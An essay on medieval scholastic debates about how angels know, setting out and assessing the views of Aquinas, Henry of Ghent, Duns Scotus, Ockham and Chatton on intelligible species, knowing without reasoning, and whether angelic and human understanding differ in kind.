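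In this simple version, all the angels know the same facts. Aquinas thought that a higher angel could also understand more about the same things, which would give it an advantage in depth as well as breadth. Even the highest angel in the example knows animals through a likeness it received, whereas God would know them through himself.

### Henry of Ghent's single habit

Henry of Ghent thought that angels need no species. In his theory, which Duns Scotus quotes at length in the *Ordinatio*, an angel knows the natures of all things through a single "habit", a settled possession of knowledge. It is like a mathematician's command of geometry, which she keeps while asleep and which lets her take up any problem in the subject when she chooses.

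Henry thought that such a habit could make things present to a mind better than species could. He held that a species, which is a form in the mind, completes the mind only as form completes matter, and that this does not make anything present to the mind as an object of thought. Knowledge, however, is by nature knowledge of something, so nobody can grasp it without also grasping what it is about. Henry believed that this is true even of knowledge God creates directly in an angel's mind.

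In his view, one habit is enough for everything, and the simpler it is, the more it contains. Even if there were infinitely many kinds of creature, an angel could go through them all, one after another, with the same habit. The habit first inclines the angel's mind towards what is most intelligible, as weight inclines a stone to fall, and the angel's will then directs the mind to one thing or another.

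Scotus finds several faults in this theory. If a habit makes its objects present because knowledge is always about something, human habits should do this even better, because their objects helped to cause them. People who had mastered a science would then not need mental images, but Henry agrees that they do. Scotus also doubts that the will can direct a natural tendency toward any object. Weight makes a stone fall, and nobody can choose to have it make the stone rise. He says it would be more sensible to suppose that the angel has many species, each of which naturally represents its own object, and that the angel chooses among them.

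This last suggestion seems right. Henry has to explain why the same habit produces a thought of dogs at one moment and of cats at another. Separate species make this easy to explain, because the angel uses one to think of dogs and another to think of cats.

### Scotus's case for one species per nature

Duns Scotus thought Aquinas's theory has much the same defect as Henry's. He agreed with Aquinas that angels have intelligible species. But he held that no created likeness can give distinct knowledge of more than one nature, so an angel needs one species for dogs, another for cats, and so on. In the invented case, he would give each of the three angels sixteen species.

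Scotus begins with an argument from infinity. Carrying several weights at once takes more strength than carrying one, and carrying infinitely many would take infinite strength. Likewise, a likeness that represents several natures distinctly must be more perfect than a likeness of one, and a likeness that could represent infinitely many would be infinitely perfect, which no created thing is. Henry accepts that his habit could extend to infinitely many natures, so the argument applies to him. Aquinas can avoid it by saying that each species covers a definite number of natures, but Scotus then asks what sets that number. If one species can cover sixteen kinds of animal, nothing about it seems to rule out a seventeenth.

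Scotus concedes that Aquinas might escape this argument, and the theory of God's ideas suggests how. Cory notes that angels' species are likenesses only of what God actually creates. The limit would then come from God's choice of what to create, and not necessarily from anything in the species itself.

Scotus also argues that every means of knowing must be able to produce one act that uses it to the full. He says his opponents deny that an angel can distinctly know all the natures under one species at the same time. This fairly describes Henry, whose angel goes through things one after another, but not Aquinas, who says that an angel can consider together everything that falls under one species. Scotus's argument still points to a difficulty for Aquinas, who also says that a mind can understand many things at once only insofar as they form one object, not insofar as they are distinct. Aquinas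 therefore has to hold that the middle angel sees dogs and cats as one object and yet sees exactly how they differ. He compares this to a fire warming different things on all sides at the same time.

Scotus also argues that a created mind can know one nature without knowing another. It therefore cannot know both through exactly the same thing, because when it knew only one, it would both have and lack that thing. The premise is persuasive for human beings, who often know about dogs but not foxes. But Aquinas could deny it for an angel that knows both through a single intelligible species, and Scotus supports it mainly by pointing to what human minds can do.

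His deepest argument is about whether the likeness or the thing comes first. He considers the objection that one likeness might represent many different things, just as one cause, such as the sun, can have many different effects. He replies that a cause comes before its effects and does not get its unity from them. A likeness in a created mind, however, comes after its object, as a measured thing comes after its measure, so one likeness can have only one object.

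Aquinas would not accept that premise about angels. He says explicitly that their species come after God's ideas but not after things. Scotus himself argues similarly against Henry that a stone is not prior to a habit God has put in an angel's mind, because the stone in no sense causes that habit. It is hard to see why a species from God should be different.

Scotus offers another account of what makes one angel's mind better than another's. He says that higher angels know more clearly, regardless of how many species they have. A clever person has as many concepts as a slow one, but sees each object more clearly and combines concepts more quickly. Scotus likewise takes Dionysius's claim that higher angels have more universal knowledge to mean that their knowledge is more complete.

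This is closer to how human intelligence seems to work than Aquinas's example of the student who understands much from little. That student may simply be making connections faster. But Aquinas's theory also explains why a higher angel can consider more things together, which greater clarity alone does not.

### Can a more general likeness be more detailed?

The more general a human concept is, the less detail it gives. "Animal" applies to more things than "dog" does but tells us less about each. Aquinas thinks this is because human concepts come from things. A likeness taken from a thing can at best be equal to it, so it cannot also contain what is peculiar to other things. Because an angel's species is closer to God, it surpasses the things it represents and can contain what is peculiar to each. Aquinas compares this to human prudence, which he regards as a likeness of both the lion's instinct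 for bold action and the fox's instinct for caution.

The comparison does not prove enough, because one thing can be better than another without containing information about it. Prudence may include whatever is good in a fox's caution, but a prudent person who had never heard of foxes could not work out from prudence how they hunt. Scotus argues that a larger number includes a smaller one as a part, so someone who understands the larger can understand the smaller. Natures do not include each other in this way, because each has something of its own that even higher natures lack. In his view, only God, who is infinite, contains them all.

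Still, Aquinas is right that generality and detail can go together. A large enough map of a country can show every street in every town. A likeness loses detail only when it covers many things by leaving out their differences, as the concept "animal" does.

The map can do this because it has more parts, however, and someone could cut it into separate maps of the towns. Aquinas needs the higher angel's species to be a single form and not a bundle of simpler ones, because an angel with a bundle would be using many species at once, which he says is impossible. His only clear example of something that represents many things in detail without having parts is God's essence, and he explains that case by God's infinity. So a likeness can be both more general and more detailed, but Aquinas has not shown that a finite likeness can be both without having parts.

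### Learning from things after all

Duns Scotus also thought that angels can learn from the things around them. He argues that, on Henry's account, if God created an angel with only its natural powers and without the knowledge Henry says it has from the start, it could never understand anything. A human in the same position could at least begin to learn through her senses, so an angel would be by nature worse equipped for knowledge than a human. Scotus directs this argument at Henry, but it also affects Aquinas, who holds that an angel knows other things through something added to its essence.

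Scotus holds that whiteness and an angel's own intellect can together cause a species of whiteness in the angel's mind. An effect can be more perfect than one of its partial causes because it also gets something from the other. A body can therefore help produce something in an angel's mind that is nobler than anything the body could produce alone.

Aquinas gave the phantasm a similar role in human knowledge, but he thought it was necessary because it is midway between material things and thoughts. Scotus holds that angels need no such intermediary. Calling the whiteness a partial cause explains how the species can be nobler than the whiteness, but not how a body can contribute to a thought at all.

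Scotus's theory does have an advantage in explaining how an angel knows of Fido's birth. Scotus distinguishes abstractive cognition, which is knowledge through a species and is possible even when the thing does not exist, from intuitive cognition, which is knowledge of a thing as present and actually existing. An angel with intuitive cognition of Fido knows that he exists now. Aquinas has to explain the same knowledge through a species that was in the angel's mind before any dogs existed.

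William of Ockham, in *Questions on the Second Book of Sentences (Reportatio)*, goes further and dispenses with species altogether, in both humans and angels. He defines a species as something that exists in the mind before an act of understanding and can remain there afterwards, even when the thing understood is absent. He admits that no argument from natural reason clearly disproves species, but he holds that we should not assume more entities than necessary, and that whatever people explain with species they can explain equally well without them.

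Ockham relies instead on intuitive cognition, through which a mind can judge at once that a thing exists, provided the thing is near enough. Afterwards the mind keeps a habit, which inclines it to think of the thing again and to judge that it once existed. Unlike a species, which comes before the act of knowing, a habit results from it. Ockham thinks experience supports the existence of habits, since people find it easier to think of a thing once they have seen it.

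According to Ockham, intuitive cognition in the ordinary course of nature requires the object to exist and to be within range. But God could give someone intuitive cognition of an object in distant Rome, or even of an object that does not exist, and the person would then judge correctly that it does not exist.

Ockham's appeal to simplicity is reasonable if things can help to cause thoughts in an angel. Someone who agrees with Aquinas that they cannot still needs species to explain how an angel knows anything outside itself. The two theories also differ on how close a guardian angel must be to know that Fido is ill. Aquinas's angel can know this from any distance, but Ockham's has to be somewhere near the dog if Ockham's rule about range applies to angels as it does to people.

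## Knowing without reasoning

Aquinas held that angels see at once, without reasoning, whatever follows from the things they naturally know. They do not even need to join a subject to a predicate to know that something is so. A human mind with all of an angel's information would still have to work out what follows from it. Someone can know Euclid's axioms for years without knowing most of his theorems, because she has to derive the theorems from the axioms.

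### What makes knowledge discursive

Aquinas thinks of reasoning as a kind of movement. In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge* he says that knowledge is discursive when a mind moves from something it already knows to something it did not know. Its knowledge of the premises must bring about its knowledge of the conclusion.

Whether a person is reasoning does not depend on speed, so someone who works through a proof in a tenth of a second has still reasoned. In Question Eight of *On Truth*, Aquinas adds that a movement is incomplete until it reaches its end, whereas an act of understanding, like an act of sight, is complete as soon as it occurs. Human understanding happens in time only because it depends on bodily senses. An angel has no senses, so a single act of its understanding has no earlier and later parts.

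An angel can still have one thought after another, as when it thinks about dogs and then about cats. This is not reasoning, because the angel does not infer what it knows about cats from what it knows about dogs. Similarly, a person leafing through an album of old friends can think of one friend and then the next without inferring anything about the second from the first.

Aquinas also distinguishes between knowing one thing *from* another, which is reasoning, and knowing one thing *in* another. A person who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained performs two acts, the first leading to the second, but seeing a stone in a mirror is a single act that takes in both the image and the stone. Aquinas uses this distinction to answer the objection that angels must reason because they know other things by means of something else, either the species that God gave them or God himself. He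 replies that angels see things in these means, as people see things in a mirror.

Aquinas gives the same answer about causes and effects. In Cory's example, a person who sees birds take fright infers that a predator is near. Aquinas's angel would see the predator in the birds' flight, without inference. This is harder to accept than the mirror example, since a gunshot could also have frightened the birds. Aquinas assumes that an effect carries a likeness of its cause, and an angel could learn from the effect only as much about the cause as that likeness contains.

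### Whether it is a defect to be unable to reason

Aquinas says in the *Summa* that angels can syllogize in the sense that they know what a syllogism is, but they do not acquire knowledge by reasoning. He is answering the objection that angels should be able to reason because human beings can, and a higher mind can do whatever a lower one can. Given the premises "all mammals breathe air" and "whales are mammals", an angel understands both premises, the conclusion that whales breathe air, and how it follows. But the angel already knew the conclusion, much as a teacher who takes a class through a familiar proof understands every step without learning anything new.

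This is a good reply if reasoning is valuable only for the knowledge it brings, as Aquinas thought. Van Nieuwenhove's *Contemplation, intellectus and simplex intuitus in Aquinas* quotes a passage in which Aquinas compares reasoning to movement, or to acquiring something, and understanding to rest, or to having it. On this view, a mind that already has knowledge lacks nothing by not reasoning its way to it.

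Angels do not know everything, however. An objector in *Question Eight* points out that humans use what they know to learn what they don't, and says that a deeper mind should be even better at this. Aquinas answers that an angel already knows everything its natural powers could reach. Reasoning cannot take it any further, so God has to reveal anything else it learns. Aquinas thinks that humans likewise cannot reason their way to the mysteries of faith. But humans, unlike angels, still have many truths to learn that are within their natural powers, and reasoning helps them learn these.

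Some respected authorities seemed to disagree that angels know without reasoning. Isidore of Seville, a seventh-century encyclopedist, wrote that demons, whom Christians regarded as fallen angels, learn by experience. Aristotle held that many memories produce experience and many experiences produce general knowledge, which sounds like reasoning. Aquinas says that a demon which has existed for longer has seen more effects of a given cause but does not understand the cause any more deeply.

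Dionysius wrote that angels move in circles, in straight lines and obliquely. Aquinas treats these movements as metaphors. An angel's knowledge of God is like a circle because it has no starting point from which the angel reasons to a conclusion. The straight line represents an angel passing on what it knows to those in its care, and the oblique path represents an angel doing this while remaining united with God.

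### What humans share with angels

Aquinas thought that humans also know some things without reasoning. Anyone who knows what wholes and parts are can see, without proof, that a whole is greater than its part. Aquinas calls such truths first principles, and says in *Question Eight* that an angel knows everything within its natural range the way humans know these principles. The highest human knowledge is therefore close to the lowest angelic knowledge. He calls angels "intellectual" because they know things in this way, and humans "rational" because they have to reason to learn most of what they know.

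Van Nieuwenhove explains that for Aquinas, seeing truths and reasoning are two activities of a single human power. People reason from principles that the mind simply sees, then check their conclusions by tracing them back to those principles. Aquinas often cites the sixth-century philosopher Boethius, who wrote that reasoning is to understanding as time is to eternity, or as a circle is to its centre.

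An angel's way of knowing is partly familiar, since people also see without reasoning that a whole is greater than its part. But Aquinas has to suppose that this kind of knowing extends much further in an angel, which sees difficult theorems just as easily.

### The angles of a triangle

A theorem of geometry can serve as a worked example, though Aquinas gives none in these discussions. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees.

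Suppose that a student knows what a triangle is and knows some basic facts about parallel lines, but has never heard of this theorem. She draws a triangle with corners A, B and C, and then draws a line through A parallel to the side BC. She reasons as follows:

1. The side AB crosses both parallel lines, so the angle it makes with the new line, on the side away from C, equals the triangle's angle at B.
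2. The side AC also crosses both lines, so the angle it makes with the new line, on the side away from B, equals the triangle's angle at C.
3. These two angles lie on either side of the triangle's own angle at A, and all three together make up a straight line, which is two right angles.
4. The triangle's angles at A, B and C therefore add up to two right angles.

If the angle at B is 50 degrees and the angle at C is 60, for example, the angle at A must be 70.

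The student first knew the facts about parallel lines and reached the theorem from them, so her knowledge of it is discursive. She also made a judgement, which Aquinas calls "composing". She started with the concepts of a triangle and of having angles that add up to two right angles, and could not tell whether the two belonged together until the proof gave her a reason to join them.

Aquinas argues that the same weakness makes people need both to reason and to judge. Reasoning compares a conclusion with a principle, and judging compares a predicate with a subject. A mind that saw every conclusion in its principle would never need to reason, and a mind that saw everything true of a subject as soon as it grasped what the subject was would never need to judge. In Aquinas's view, human beings have to do both because their intellectual light is weak, so their first grasp of a thing leaves out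 most of what is true of it.

An angel, by contrast, would grasp what a triangle is and see the sum of its angles in the same act, much as the student sees that a triangle has three sides. It would also see how the sum depends on the facts about parallel lines, so it would know the proof as well as the result.

In the same act, the angel would know that the angles do not add up to three right angles. An objector says that affirmation and denial are further apart than any two natures, so an angel that needs different species for different natures must also need different species for affirmation and denial. Aquinas replies that affirmation and denial are close together in knowledge, because anyone who knows that a statement is true also knows that its denial is false.

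Another objector notes that angels in the Bible speak to people in ordinary affirmative and negative sentences. Aquinas says this proves only that angels understand such sentences. They know complex things in a simple way, just as they know material things in an immaterial way.

The sum of a triangle's angles depends on the surface as well as on the triangle. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around from each other, has three right angles. For an angel to see the theorem in full, its grasp of a triangle's nature would therefore have to include what a flat surface is and what follows when a triangle is drawn on one.

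### Morning and evening knowledge

Angels who see God have another way of knowing things besides their species. Medieval theologians described it in terms that Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430, had first used to solve a problem in Genesis. The book divides creation into six days, each with an evening and a morning, but God does not make the sun until the fourth.

Augustine took the days of creation in Genesis to be a single "day" of angelic knowledge, directed in turn to six classes of created things. Morning begins a day, so morning knowledge is the angels' knowledge of things in the Word, the second person of the Trinity, from whom all things come. Evening ends a day, so evening knowledge is their knowledge of things as they exist in themselves, after God has made them.

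In *Question Eight* Aquinas uses this scheme to explain why Genesis mentions the evening first. An angel first knew itself, and this was the evening of the first day. It then turned to praise its maker, and in the Word it saw the next thing God would create, the firmament or sky. This was both the end of the first day and the morning of the second. The angels who stopped at themselves became night, but no night followed any of the evenings, because the good angels always turned back from creatures to God.

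Aquinas then argues that morning and evening knowledge can be about exactly the same thing but differ in the means by which the angel knows it. In morning knowledge, the angel knows the thing "in the Word", and the means is God. In evening knowledge, the means is something created, such as one of the angel's species. Aquinas does not take knowing a thing "in the Word" to mean knowing the existence it has in God, because whatever is in God is God, so this would be knowledge of the creator and not of the creature.

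Morning knowledge is the better of the two, because God represents each thing more clearly than any created likeness does. Augustine compared the two to knowing a line by conceiving it in the mind and knowing a line drawn in the dust.

Aquinas argues in *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge* that angels who see God can also use their evening knowledge, even though they never stop seeing him, because a mind can perform two acts at once if one is directed to the other. A person can want a goal and the means to it at the same moment. Someone who has already learned a proof can likewise see the principles, and the conclusion through them, in the same instant, without having to reason from one to the other.

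### Scotus on what angels could work out

Other theologians held that angels do not reason. Alexander of Hales, a Franciscan master who died in 1245, distinguished the human "intellect with reason", which joins and divides concepts and moves step by step, from the angelic intellect, which does neither.

Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio II/D1/Q6*, asks whether an angel and a human soul differ in species. He is certain that they do, because a soul is by nature the form of a body and an angel is not. But he rejects the proposal that the basic difference is that souls reason and angels do not. If seeing and reasoning required two kinds of intellect, he argues, every human being would need both, since people see first principles and reason to conclusions. A soul in heaven would need both too, because it sees God without reasoning but can reason about other things.

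Aquinas could accept this argument as far as it goes, since he agreed that humans see and reason with the same power. His angels differ from humans in that they never need to reason.

Scotus then asks what it could mean that an angel does not understand discursively. It might mean that an angel who knew some principles but not their conclusions could not work the conclusions out. Scotus thinks this inability would be a defect, because the ability to get from known things to unknown ones is a perfection, even though it makes up for an imperfection in human beings.

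Knowing without reasoning might instead mean that an angel has every conclusion actually in mind from the beginning, and so has nothing left to work out. Scotus says this is false, because an angel does not think distinctly of everything from the start. Aquinas also holds that an angel is not always considering all that it knows.

The remaining possibility is that an angel has all the conclusions stored from the beginning, even when it is not thinking of them. But God could also give a human soul the conclusions together with the principles. That soul would not reason either, since it could not acquire knowledge it already had, but it would still be human. Scotus believed that the soul of Christ was in fact like this.

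This is a strong objection to part of what Aquinas says. He gives two explanations of why angels do not reason. In *Question Eight* he emphasises that they are full of knowledge from their creation, and Scotus is right that a human soul could be full in the same way. In the *Summa* he adds that their intellectual light is stronger. The two explanations have different implications if God reveals to an angel a new principle from which other truths follow. If the angel had only the knowledge it was created with, it would have to work out the consequences, whereas with a strong enough light it would see them as soon as it saw the principle. Aquinas does not discuss this case in either place, but the second explanation would also answer Scotus's charge of a defect. The angel would learn something new without reasoning, because it would see the conclusion *in* the principle, in one act.

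In this question, Scotus argues that a created mind is better off with the ability to reason, though he does not say that angels do reason. He also suggests that the intellects of angels and humans, considered simply as intellects, may not differ in species. An ox and an eagle are different species, he says, but their sight is the same kind of power. He admits that this suggestion may be open to doubt, and his main answer does not depend on it.

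The modern philosopher Howard Kainz connects Scotus's view of angelic reasoning with a belief that angels contain an "incorporeal" matter. Scotus's arguments about reasoning in the *Ordinatio* do not support this connection, since he never mentions matter in angels in them. He also says that an angel is not by nature the form of any matter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it contains some. Scotus may have thought otherwise earlier in his career. The 2006 critical edition presents the questions on the soul that defend spiritual matter as an early work of his, though some scholars have doubted that he wrote them.

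### Ockham and Chatton on what a judgement is about

Aquinas treats the joining of concepts as a sign of weakness, but William of Ockham treats it as part of knowing that something is true. Brower-Toland's *How Chatton Changed Ockham's Mind* describes a theory that Ockham shared with Walter Chatton, a slightly younger Franciscan who persistently criticised him. On this theory, thought is a mental language in which concepts are the words. The mind can combine anything it grasps singly with something else to form a mental sentence, "this is that". It can merely consider the sentence, or also judge it by assenting or dissenting.

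Ockham and Chatton disagreed about what people assent to when they judge. Ockham at first held that they assent to the mental sentence. He thought that only sentences can be true, and he did not believe in abstract propositions that exist apart from anyone's thinking or speaking. He also agreed with Aristotle that scientific knowledge is of universal and necessary truths. In his view, nothing outside the mind is universal, and only God exists necessarily. But a mental sentence can be universal, and it can be necessary in the sense that it is true whenever anyone forms it.

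Chatton replied that people normally assent to things outside the mind, not to sentences in it. Brower-Toland argues that these criticisms persuaded Ockham to change his theory until it was fairly close to Chatton's.

As she describes it, this dispute was about the objects of judgement, not about whether angels think in propositions, but it has consequences for Aquinas's angels. Ockham discusses angelic and human intellects together in the question where he rejects intelligible species. If his early theory of judgement also covers both, an angel that grasped a triangle without forming a mental sentence would not yet know anything true about it.

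Chatton agreed with Ockham that judging requires a mental sentence, though he thought the mind assents to things and not to the sentence. If angels also need a mental sentence to judge, they have to compose and divide on either man's theory. Chatton's theory would then suit Aquinas no better than Ockham's, even though it could let an angel assent to the triangle itself.

### Whether such knowledge is possible

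A mind can, without contradiction, know a theorem and its proof in a single act. A geometer who has known the triangle theorem for years can glance at a triangle with the extra line and take in the whole argument. She once had to reason, but by Aquinas's definition she is not reasoning now. An angel would know the theorem this way from the start.

A mind that saw a whole proof at once could still grasp its order, and so know why the theorem was true. The premises come before the conclusion in the sense that they support it, and seeing this does not have to take time. People can see at a glance that a bridge rests on its piers, without looking first at the piers and then at the bridge.

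Aquinas's claim about judgement is harder to defend than his claim that angels do not reason. A thought can have parts even if nobody has put it together piece by piece, and he needs only this to say that angels do not reason. But he also says that an angel knows the theorem by a simple perception, with no subject and predicate. On his own account, a human being who merely thinks of a triangle has not claimed anything that could be true or false. He could answer that this is because the human concept leaves so much out. If an angel's grasp of a triangle already includes everything true of triangles, a judgement would add nothing.

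That answer is plausible for a fact such as "a triangle has three sides". It is less convincing for a conditional such as "if the surface is flat, the angles add up to two right angles". The converse, "if the angles add up to two right angles, the surface is flat", is a different truth, although it mentions the same things. A mind that knows the difference must somehow represent which part depends on which. Aquinas says that angels know complex things simply, but he does not explain how a simple act could do this.

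The number of truths an angel would have to see is also a problem, because infinitely many theorems follow from a few principles of geometry and an angel's mind is finite. Sometimes a single insight covers infinitely many of them. A polygon with *n* sides divides into *n* − 2 triangles, so its angles add up to 2(*n* − 2) right angles, which is four for a square, six for a pentagon and eight for a hexagon. Anyone who understands this knows something about infinitely many shapes without considering each one.

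Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no step-by-step procedure can settle every question about whole numbers. Aquinas says that an angel who grasps a nature understands whatever anyone could truly affirm or deny of it. If this applies to numbers, the angel would know more than any fixed method of reasoning could establish. Such a mind could still exist, but its knowledge could not come from reasoning by fixed rules, however fast. Aquinas would have to attribute all of it to the angel's stronger light, and he says little about how that light works.

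## Whether the difference is one of kind, and what a human can know across it

According to Aquinas, angels know the world without learning about it and see conclusions without reasoning to them. This might be a different kind of act from human understanding, or the same kind done much better. Passages in Aquinas support each view.

In *The Intellective Powers*, a question of the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that reason and intellect must be separate powers in human beings, because humans share intellect with the angels but only humans have reason. He replies that humans reach the understanding angels have, though imperfectly. The angels' power of knowing is therefore "not of a different genus" from human reason, but is related to it as the perfect to the imperfect, which sounds like a difference of degree.

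A few questions earlier, in *Whether the soul is of the same species as an angel*, Aquinas had argued that souls and angels differ in species. He was opposing Origen, a third-century Greek theologian who thought they were all of one species and had become unequal through their own free choices. Aquinas answers with his argument that two forms without matter cannot belong to the same species, and that different species are never equal. An objector says that intellect is the noblest thing in both a soul and an angel, so they are alike in what matters most. Aquinas replies that many grades of being have intellect, just as many grades of animal have senses without all being of one species.

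These passages are consistent. In Cory's example, horses and oysters are both animals, but horses are the more perfect kind. Humans and angels can likewise share a genus, belong to different species within it, and rank as lower and higher. But a difference in species does not settle whether their *knowing* differs in kind. By the argument from matter, two angels differ in species just as an angel and a soul do, yet Aquinas describes all angels as knowing in the same way, the higher ones through fewer likenesses.

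He comes closer to the question in his early commentary on Lombard, in a passage Richard Taylor translated in 2012 under the heading *Soul and Intellect*. Theologians had proposed five differences between angels and souls. Some said that a soul can unite with a body and an angel cannot. Others said that angels are intellectual and humans rational, or that an angel's mind receives only from what is above it, while a human mind also receives from phantasms. The other two proposals were that an angel's choice is final, while a human will can change from good to bad and back, and that only humans have a voice for speech.

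Aquinas gives one reason for all five, that a soul has more potency and less actuality than any angel. He says an angel has intellect in full light, while the soul has it as if in shadow. Because the soul is the lowest of minds, it is close enough to material things to share its existence with a body. This union gives it senses, and it has to work from what they supply.

For Aquinas, a difference of degree can bring about a difference of kind. This leaves open whether human and angelic knowing lie on one scale, so that a human who kept improving would come to know as angels do.

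### The apprentice and the master

Cory reports that interpreters, such as Julien Péghaire in *Intellectus et ratio*, usually place human and angelic intellects on one scale. On this reading, humans form propositions and build arguments because they can grasp so little in a single act, while angels take in large stretches of reality at once. She compares the two to an apprentice and a master silversmith making the same sort of vase. The apprentice needs many slow, faulty movements to do what the master does in a few exact ones.

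Quinn (1996), in *Aquinas's Model of Mind*, similarly thinks that Aquinas took the angelic intellect as the standard for a created mind and saw the human intellect as a weak, slow version of it. His best evidence comes from an article of the *Summa* on whether the soul can understand anything after death. Aquinas says there that the light of intellect divides as it gets further from God, like lines spreading from the centre of a circle. Human minds are the furthest from God and need the most likenesses, just as slow students need to be taken through a subject case by case. According to Aquinas, God joined human souls to bodies so that the senses could supply these cases.

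Quinn finds a tone of regret in this article. Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that the human mind properly works with the senses, but says that understanding by turning to something higher is nobler in itself than understanding by turning to phantasms.

The reading also fits Aquinas's comparison of angelic knowledge to the human grasp of first principles. In that comparison, angelic knowledge is an extension of something humans already do.

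### Two ways of being general

Cory agrees that Aquinas ranks human knowing below angelic knowing, but she thinks the ranking follows from a more basic difference. Aquinas holds that an act takes its kind from the form through which someone performs it. A human understands through likenesses that come from things, and an angel through likenesses copied from the ideas by which God makes things. Their acts of understanding therefore differ in kind, and Cory argues that what they understand differs too.

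She relies on a distinction, common among medieval writers, between three senses of "universal", meaning something that is one and relates to many. The first is the nature in things themselves, such as whatever makes Fido a dog. The second is the general notion that a mind takes from things, which comes after them. The third is the pattern that comes before things, like the form of a house in a builder's mind. Aquinas says in his commentary on Lombard that angels have universals of the third kind but build nothing with them, like someone who knows how to build and only thinks about it.

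Cory distinguishes the "abstracted universal" that humans grasp from the "exemplar universal" that angels grasp. The abstracted universal "dog" is what a dog is, considered without reference to any particular dog. It applies equally to Fido and Spot because it leaves out whatever distinguishes them, so there is always more to Fido than it contains. The exemplar universal, which she writes as "Dog", is the perfection of dogs as it exists in their source. An angel knows Fido as one expression of Dog, which every dog imitates in a limited way and all dogs together do not exhaust.

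She illustrates the difference with colour. The abstracted universal relates to Fido as the concept of colour relates to blue, one of the many things the concept fits. The exemplar universal relates to Fido as white light relates to blue light, which seems to come out of white light. She admits that the comparison is imperfect because white light is really a mixture.

Other interpreters, including Péghaire, had taken an angel's likeness to be a human concept with additions, so that it covered the nature of dogs plus the individual features of Fido, Spot and the rest. Cory thinks this misses the difference in structure. A human being perceives Fido through the senses, understands what a dog is through the intellect, and has to put the two together. An angel knows Fido *by* knowing Dog, so it doesn't need this step.

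Her distinction also gives a new explanation of why human thought needs images. A dog can exist without belonging to Mrs Smith, but nothing can be a dog without being an individual made of matter. Someone who thinks only of what a dog is in general therefore hasn't fully understood what a dog is. She must also think of that nature as existing in some individual, which her senses or imagination must supply. On this view, images are part of the thought, whereas the comparison with slow students suggests they are only aids to it.

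On Cory's account, an angel at the premiere of Beethoven's Ninth would not hear the symphony, because hearing requires ears. It would still know that particular performance as directly as the audience did, though through a different kind of experience, whereas a recluse who read everything about the concert would know it only secondhand. The angel would not feel shaken by the sound, just as an angel at a campfire would know the fire's warmth but not what it is like for skin to grow warm.

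### A vet with a perfect file

A variation on Cory's example of sick Fido distinguishes the two readings. Suppose the human vet has a flawless memory, thinks instantly, and has a file containing every fact about every living dog. She is now very close to an angel if humans lack only reach and speed, but no closer than before if Cory is right, because her concept of a dog is still separate from her file. She still has to look at the animal on the table to find out whether he is Fido, and whether he has got worse since someone last updated the file.

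This supports Cory's reading of Aquinas. Aquinas objected that an angel would have to be aware of Fido before it could apply general knowledge to him. The vet with her file has the same problem, and working faster would not solve it. The usual reading is still right that Aquinas ranks minds by how much they grasp in a single act. Cory accepts that he ranks angels above humans, and one angel above another, in this way.

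Cory's own account has two difficulties. Gregory Doolan, who has written a book on Aquinas's theory of divine ideas, holds that God's idea of Fido causes Fido, rather than a more general idea of dogs. If so, an angel that knew all dogs through a single likeness would seem to have a copy of many ideas, which is close to the view that Cory rejects. She suggests that the idea "Dog" and the idea "Fido" may be identical, since God never creates dogness in general but always a particular dog. The passage they disagree about allows either reading. Her account also doesn't resolve how something without parts can contain every dog in detail, since her best comparison, white light, does have parts.

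Cory ends with a puzzle she leaves unsolved. Aquinas believed that a human soul survives death and that, once it no longer has bodily senses, God gives it likenesses of the sort angels have. He calls this natural for a soul in that state. The same human intellect can therefore know in both ways, so Cory calls these "embodied" and "non-embodied" knowing rather than human and angelic. But it is then unclear why living people do not also have these likenesses. If their bodies prevent it, the body looks like a handicap, but Aquinas insists that the soul has a body for its own good.

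In the article on the soul after death, Aquinas argues that likenesses as general as an angel's would give the weaker human mind only vague and confused knowledge, so it does better with likenesses taken from things. A soul after death has the angelic kind of likeness but is not strong enough to use it well. Aquinas therefore needs both a difference in kind between the likenesses humans and angels ordinarily use and a difference of degree in the strength of their minds.

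### Scotus on what an angel is and what it can do

Duns Scotus, who denies that reasoning sets souls apart from angels, also rejects the proposal that their primary difference is that a soul can unite with matter and an angel cannot. He argues that matter exists for the sake of form, not the reverse. A deer has different limbs from a lion because it has a different soul, and likewise a soul's fitness for a body must result from something in the soul's own nature.

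In his view, what a thing is comes before what it can do. His example is the sun, which medieval science credited with the power to generate plants. Something else given this power would not become a sun. Likewise, an angel is first a certain kind of being, and its way of acting follows from that. He adds that, strictly, a soul is only part of a species, since the species is the human being. Aquinas says the same in the *Summa*, although in his early commentary he also counted the soul as a species in its own right.

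Scotus suggests that angels and souls may differ in species while their intellects do not. He defends this by arguing that two beings can differ in species without differing in every feature. A stone and a human, for example, are very unlike, but each is one thing, and being one does not seem to be something different in each.

Scotus also argues from happiness in heaven, which consists in seeing God, that human and angelic intellects do not differ in species. If they did, their visions of God would too. Every member of a higher species surpasses every member of a lower one, so either every angel in heaven would be happier than every human there, or every human would be happier than every angel. He thinks both are false, because some souls are happier than some angels and some angels are happier than some souls.

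He allows that the intellects could still differ in species if God is the whole cause of the vision and minds merely receive it, because a form's species does not depend on what receives it. Whiteness, for example, is the same in stone and in wood.

None of this is a strong objection to Aquinas as Cory reads him. Her argument depends on the likenesses through which minds know, and Aquinas holds that neither humans nor angels in heaven see God through a created likeness. Scotus's comparison with the eyesight of an ox and an eagle has a similar weakness. Both animals see because colours act on their eyes, but Aquinas denies that dogs act on an angel's mind. The comparison works better within Scotus's own theory, in which angels can also learn from things.

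Later followers of Aquinas distinguished angelic from human intellects in another way, by their proper objects. The Thomist chapter *Divine Eminence* identifies these as spiritual realities for an angel and sensible ones for a human. Scotus would not have accepted this as a basic difference, because he held that both intellects are directed to objects of the same sort.

### Avempace's ladder and Averroes's union

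If angels know in a way that humans never experience, it is hard to see how humans could know much about them. The question also mattered to Aquinas because some philosophers believed that the highest human happiness, available in this life, consists in understanding what a separate substance is and so sharing its knowledge of God. In the third book of his *Summa Contra Gentiles*, he explains that a separate substance knows God by knowing its own essence, because an effect contains a likeness of its cause. It therefore knows God better than a human can through argument or faith.

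Avempace, or Ibn Bajja, a philosopher from Muslim Spain who died in the 1130s, thought that people could come to know immaterial substances through the sciences. Ramón Guerrero (2015) explains in *Avempace en las obras de santo Tomás de Aquino* that Aquinas knew Avempace's views only through Averroes, and found them useful because refuting them helped to confirm his own position.

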